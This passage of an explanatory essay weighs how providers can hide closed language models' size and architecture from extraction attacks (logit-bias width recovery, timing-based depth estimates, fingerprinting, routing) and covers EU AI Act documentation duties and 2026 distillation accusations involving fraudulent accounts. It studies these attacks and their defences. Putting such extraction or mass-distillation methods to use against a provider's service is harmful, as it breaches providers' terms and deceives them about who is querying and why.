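Decoys, such as the artificial dimensions that made GPT-2 Small look wider than it is, harm customers less because they barely affect the model's predictions. An observer who suspects this trick can treat a measured width as no more than an upper limit. A more thorough defence would remove the softmax bottleneck by replacing the output matrix with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them. In Carlini and colleagues' version, the second matrix alone would need at least 10 billion parameters for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Finlayson and colleagues cite other architectures that avoid the bottleneck and perform well, but to use one, the provider would have to train a new model.

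Rate limits work best against methods that need many requests. At 10,000 requests a minute, NightVision's median of 10 billion requests would take almost two years. Google has capped log-probability requests more tightly. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reports reaching the daily maximum after three calls, but a cap that low also makes the feature useless for ordinary work. No limit that ordinary users would tolerate could stop someone from asking the 1,311 factual questions in Li's test of model size, or from identifying a model by 40 one-word answers, as Parikh did.

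Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias requests for any one prompt. A limit that depended on the model's width would reveal that width. An attacker could also divide the requests among many accounts, so the provider would have to pool records of all its customers' prompts, which would create a privacy risk. The researchers also considered software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests, but noted that attackers had often evaded it.

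### Delays

None of these measures hides how long a response takes. A provider could hide it completely only by making every response as slow as the slowest. GPT-6 Astra's first token took between 2.46 and 214 seconds depending on the effort setting, so customers at the lowest setting would wait 87 times as long for it.

Random delays are more tolerable but less effective. If they vary by about a second, the average of 10,000 requests is still accurate to about a hundredth of a second. NightVision compares long prompts with short ones, so the average delay doesn't affect its results.

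A provider could distort NightVision's estimate of a model's depth by adding a delay that grows with the length of the prompt. If long prompts took 25% longer to process, a model with 32 layers would appear to have 40, but customers with long documents would have to wait longer. Added delays can only make a model look larger than it is, because a provider can slow a model down at will but can't make it faster than its hardware allows.

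Providers can close some timing leaks without giving up much. They can remove the server's own timings from responses, because few customers need them. They can also let each customer's stored prompts speed up only that customer's requests.

### Hidden reasoning, routing and restricted access

Hiding a model's reasoning removes most of the text it writes for a hard problem. Some providers return a summary instead, which can't contain more information about the model than the full text did. The final answer, the delay and usually the number of reasoning tokens remain visible. A provider could stop reporting that number, but then customers couldn't check their bills. Hiding the reasoning also prevents customers from seeing where an answer went wrong, or whether the model reached a correct one by luck.

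Routing requests among several models makes measurements harder to interpret. Suppose a provider randomly sends half of all requests to a model that scores 80% on Li's factual questions and half to one that scores 50%. On Li's revised line, these scores correspond to about 3.2 trillion and 42 billion parameters. An observer would measure 65% and estimate 370 billion, which is wrong for both models. Asking each question eight times would expose the mixture, because the larger model would answer at least once 99.6% of the time. Random routing would also give customers the weaker model for half of their requests. Routing by difficulty would reduce this loss of quality, but hard test questions would then go to the stronger model and reveal its abilities.

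The strictest measure is to refuse access. OpenAI doesn't serve customers in China, Russia or Iran, and its rivals have similar restrictions. When this works, it closes every channel for the people it excludes, but many of them turn to resellers. Zhang and colleagues' audit of shadow APIs found that people without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Of the 187 papers that used these services, 116 had passed peer review. Many of the tested endpoints failed to match the model they claimed to serve, so some of that research may describe the wrong model.

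### Whether the facts are worth hiding

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design to protect itself from competitors and to avoid making attacks easier. But in 2024 it let Carlini and colleagues publish the widths of ada and babbage, which it had retired. It did not let them publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still in use.

The researchers who extracted these facts thought the immediate harm was small, although they had reason to stress the importance of their results. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer, but they worried that later attacks might recover more. Finlayson and colleagues argued that a competitor couldn't use the width to improve its own model or to work out the exact parameters of the output matrix.

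A rival would gain more from the width, depth and parameter count together, but developers of open-weight models have already published complete architectures for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. An architecture also doesn't include the training data or method, which are probably harder to reproduce. Secrecy about size seems to protect a provider's costs and profit margins better than it protects the knowledge needed to build the model. That is a legitimate commercial interest, but a weaker argument for secrecy than one about safety.

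Publishing a closed model's parameter count would require no change to the API, and it would help researchers tell whether the model is better designed or simply bigger. But it wouldn't help customers check which model they are buying, because a dishonest reseller could publish the correct count for the advertised model while running another.

To check which model they are using, customers need evidence from the responses themselves. Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to keep offering log-probabilities so that customers could check a model's signature. The restrictions that hide a model's width from rivals therefore also deprive auditors of one of their best tools. Text fingerprints still work, but their results are less certain.

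### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind most chatbots, to document each model's architecture and number of parameters, among other details (Article 53 and Annex XI). Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, but they do not have to publish it, and the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

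Providers must also give some documentation to companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems. Under Annex XII, this must again include the architecture and the number of parameters. However, Article 53 makes this duty subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets, and doesn't specify how much a provider may withhold on those grounds.

Ordinary users get neither document. Providers must publish a summary of the training content, but need not disclose the model's size. The Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from both documentation duties if their weights and architecture are public, unless they are classed as posing systemic risk. Neither annex specifies whether the number of parameters means the total or the active count, and the two can differ tenfold or more in a mixture-of-experts model.

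The law therefore does more to help regulators oversee models than to help the public compare them. An official at the AI Office can find out how large GPT-6 Astra is, while a researcher still has to estimate it.

### Copying abilities through responses

A company can copy much of what a model does without knowing anything about its design, by collecting the model's responses to many prompts and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. The second model can have a different width, depth and size. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI, Anthropic and most other providers forbid customers to distil theirs.

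Hiding a model's architecture does nothing to prevent copying, but removing log-probabilities makes copying less efficient. In Dong's example, the model gave the label "Positive" a probability of about 0.8%. A copier who sees the log-probabilities learns this from one request, while one who sees only the label would need about 125 requests, on average, to get "Positive" once.

When they published their attack in 2024, Carlini and colleagues wrote that distilling a model generally wasn't cheaper than training one. By 2026, distillation had become the providers' main public complaint. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers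 of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives the figures for each company. Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) reports a larger accusation, which Anthropic made in June against operators it linked to Alibaba.

| Accused | Month in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
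| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | coding agents |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | June | 28 million | not given |

In February, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models, in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). In September, it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation that same month, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026).

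The accused companies have said little in response. Liu asked the three companies in the February case for comment and reported no answer. Liu also noted that DeepSeek had not publicly addressed OpenAI's claims. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors.

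Anthropic can see the accounts and prompts on its own service, so its claims about traffic are credible, but outsiders can't check them or the link to particular companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it used the February case to support export controls on advanced chips, a policy it had long favoured. The traffic doesn't show how much distillation improved the accused companies' models. EconoTimes adds that the published claims don't measure how large a role distillation plays in China's AI sector as a whole.

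If the February figures are right, rate limits can do little to stop copying, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't stand out from ordinary use. According to Tom's Hardware, one network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many prompts were repetitive and aimed at the same few skills. Copying on this scale can also be cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the output would cost $640,000, about a fifth of NightVision's bill for a rough estimate of one model's width.

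Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder, because another model learns much more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. But Anthropic's allegations suggest that it doesn't stop determined copiers. Anthropic said that copiers had prompted Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A model that explains its answer on request provides useful training text, even if the explanation differs from its hidden reasoning.

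Hiding a model's reasoning gives even less protection to the skills that account for most of the February traffic. A coding agent has to send its edits and commands to the customer's computer, which carries them out. Someone copying the model can record every step and train another model on the ones that worked.
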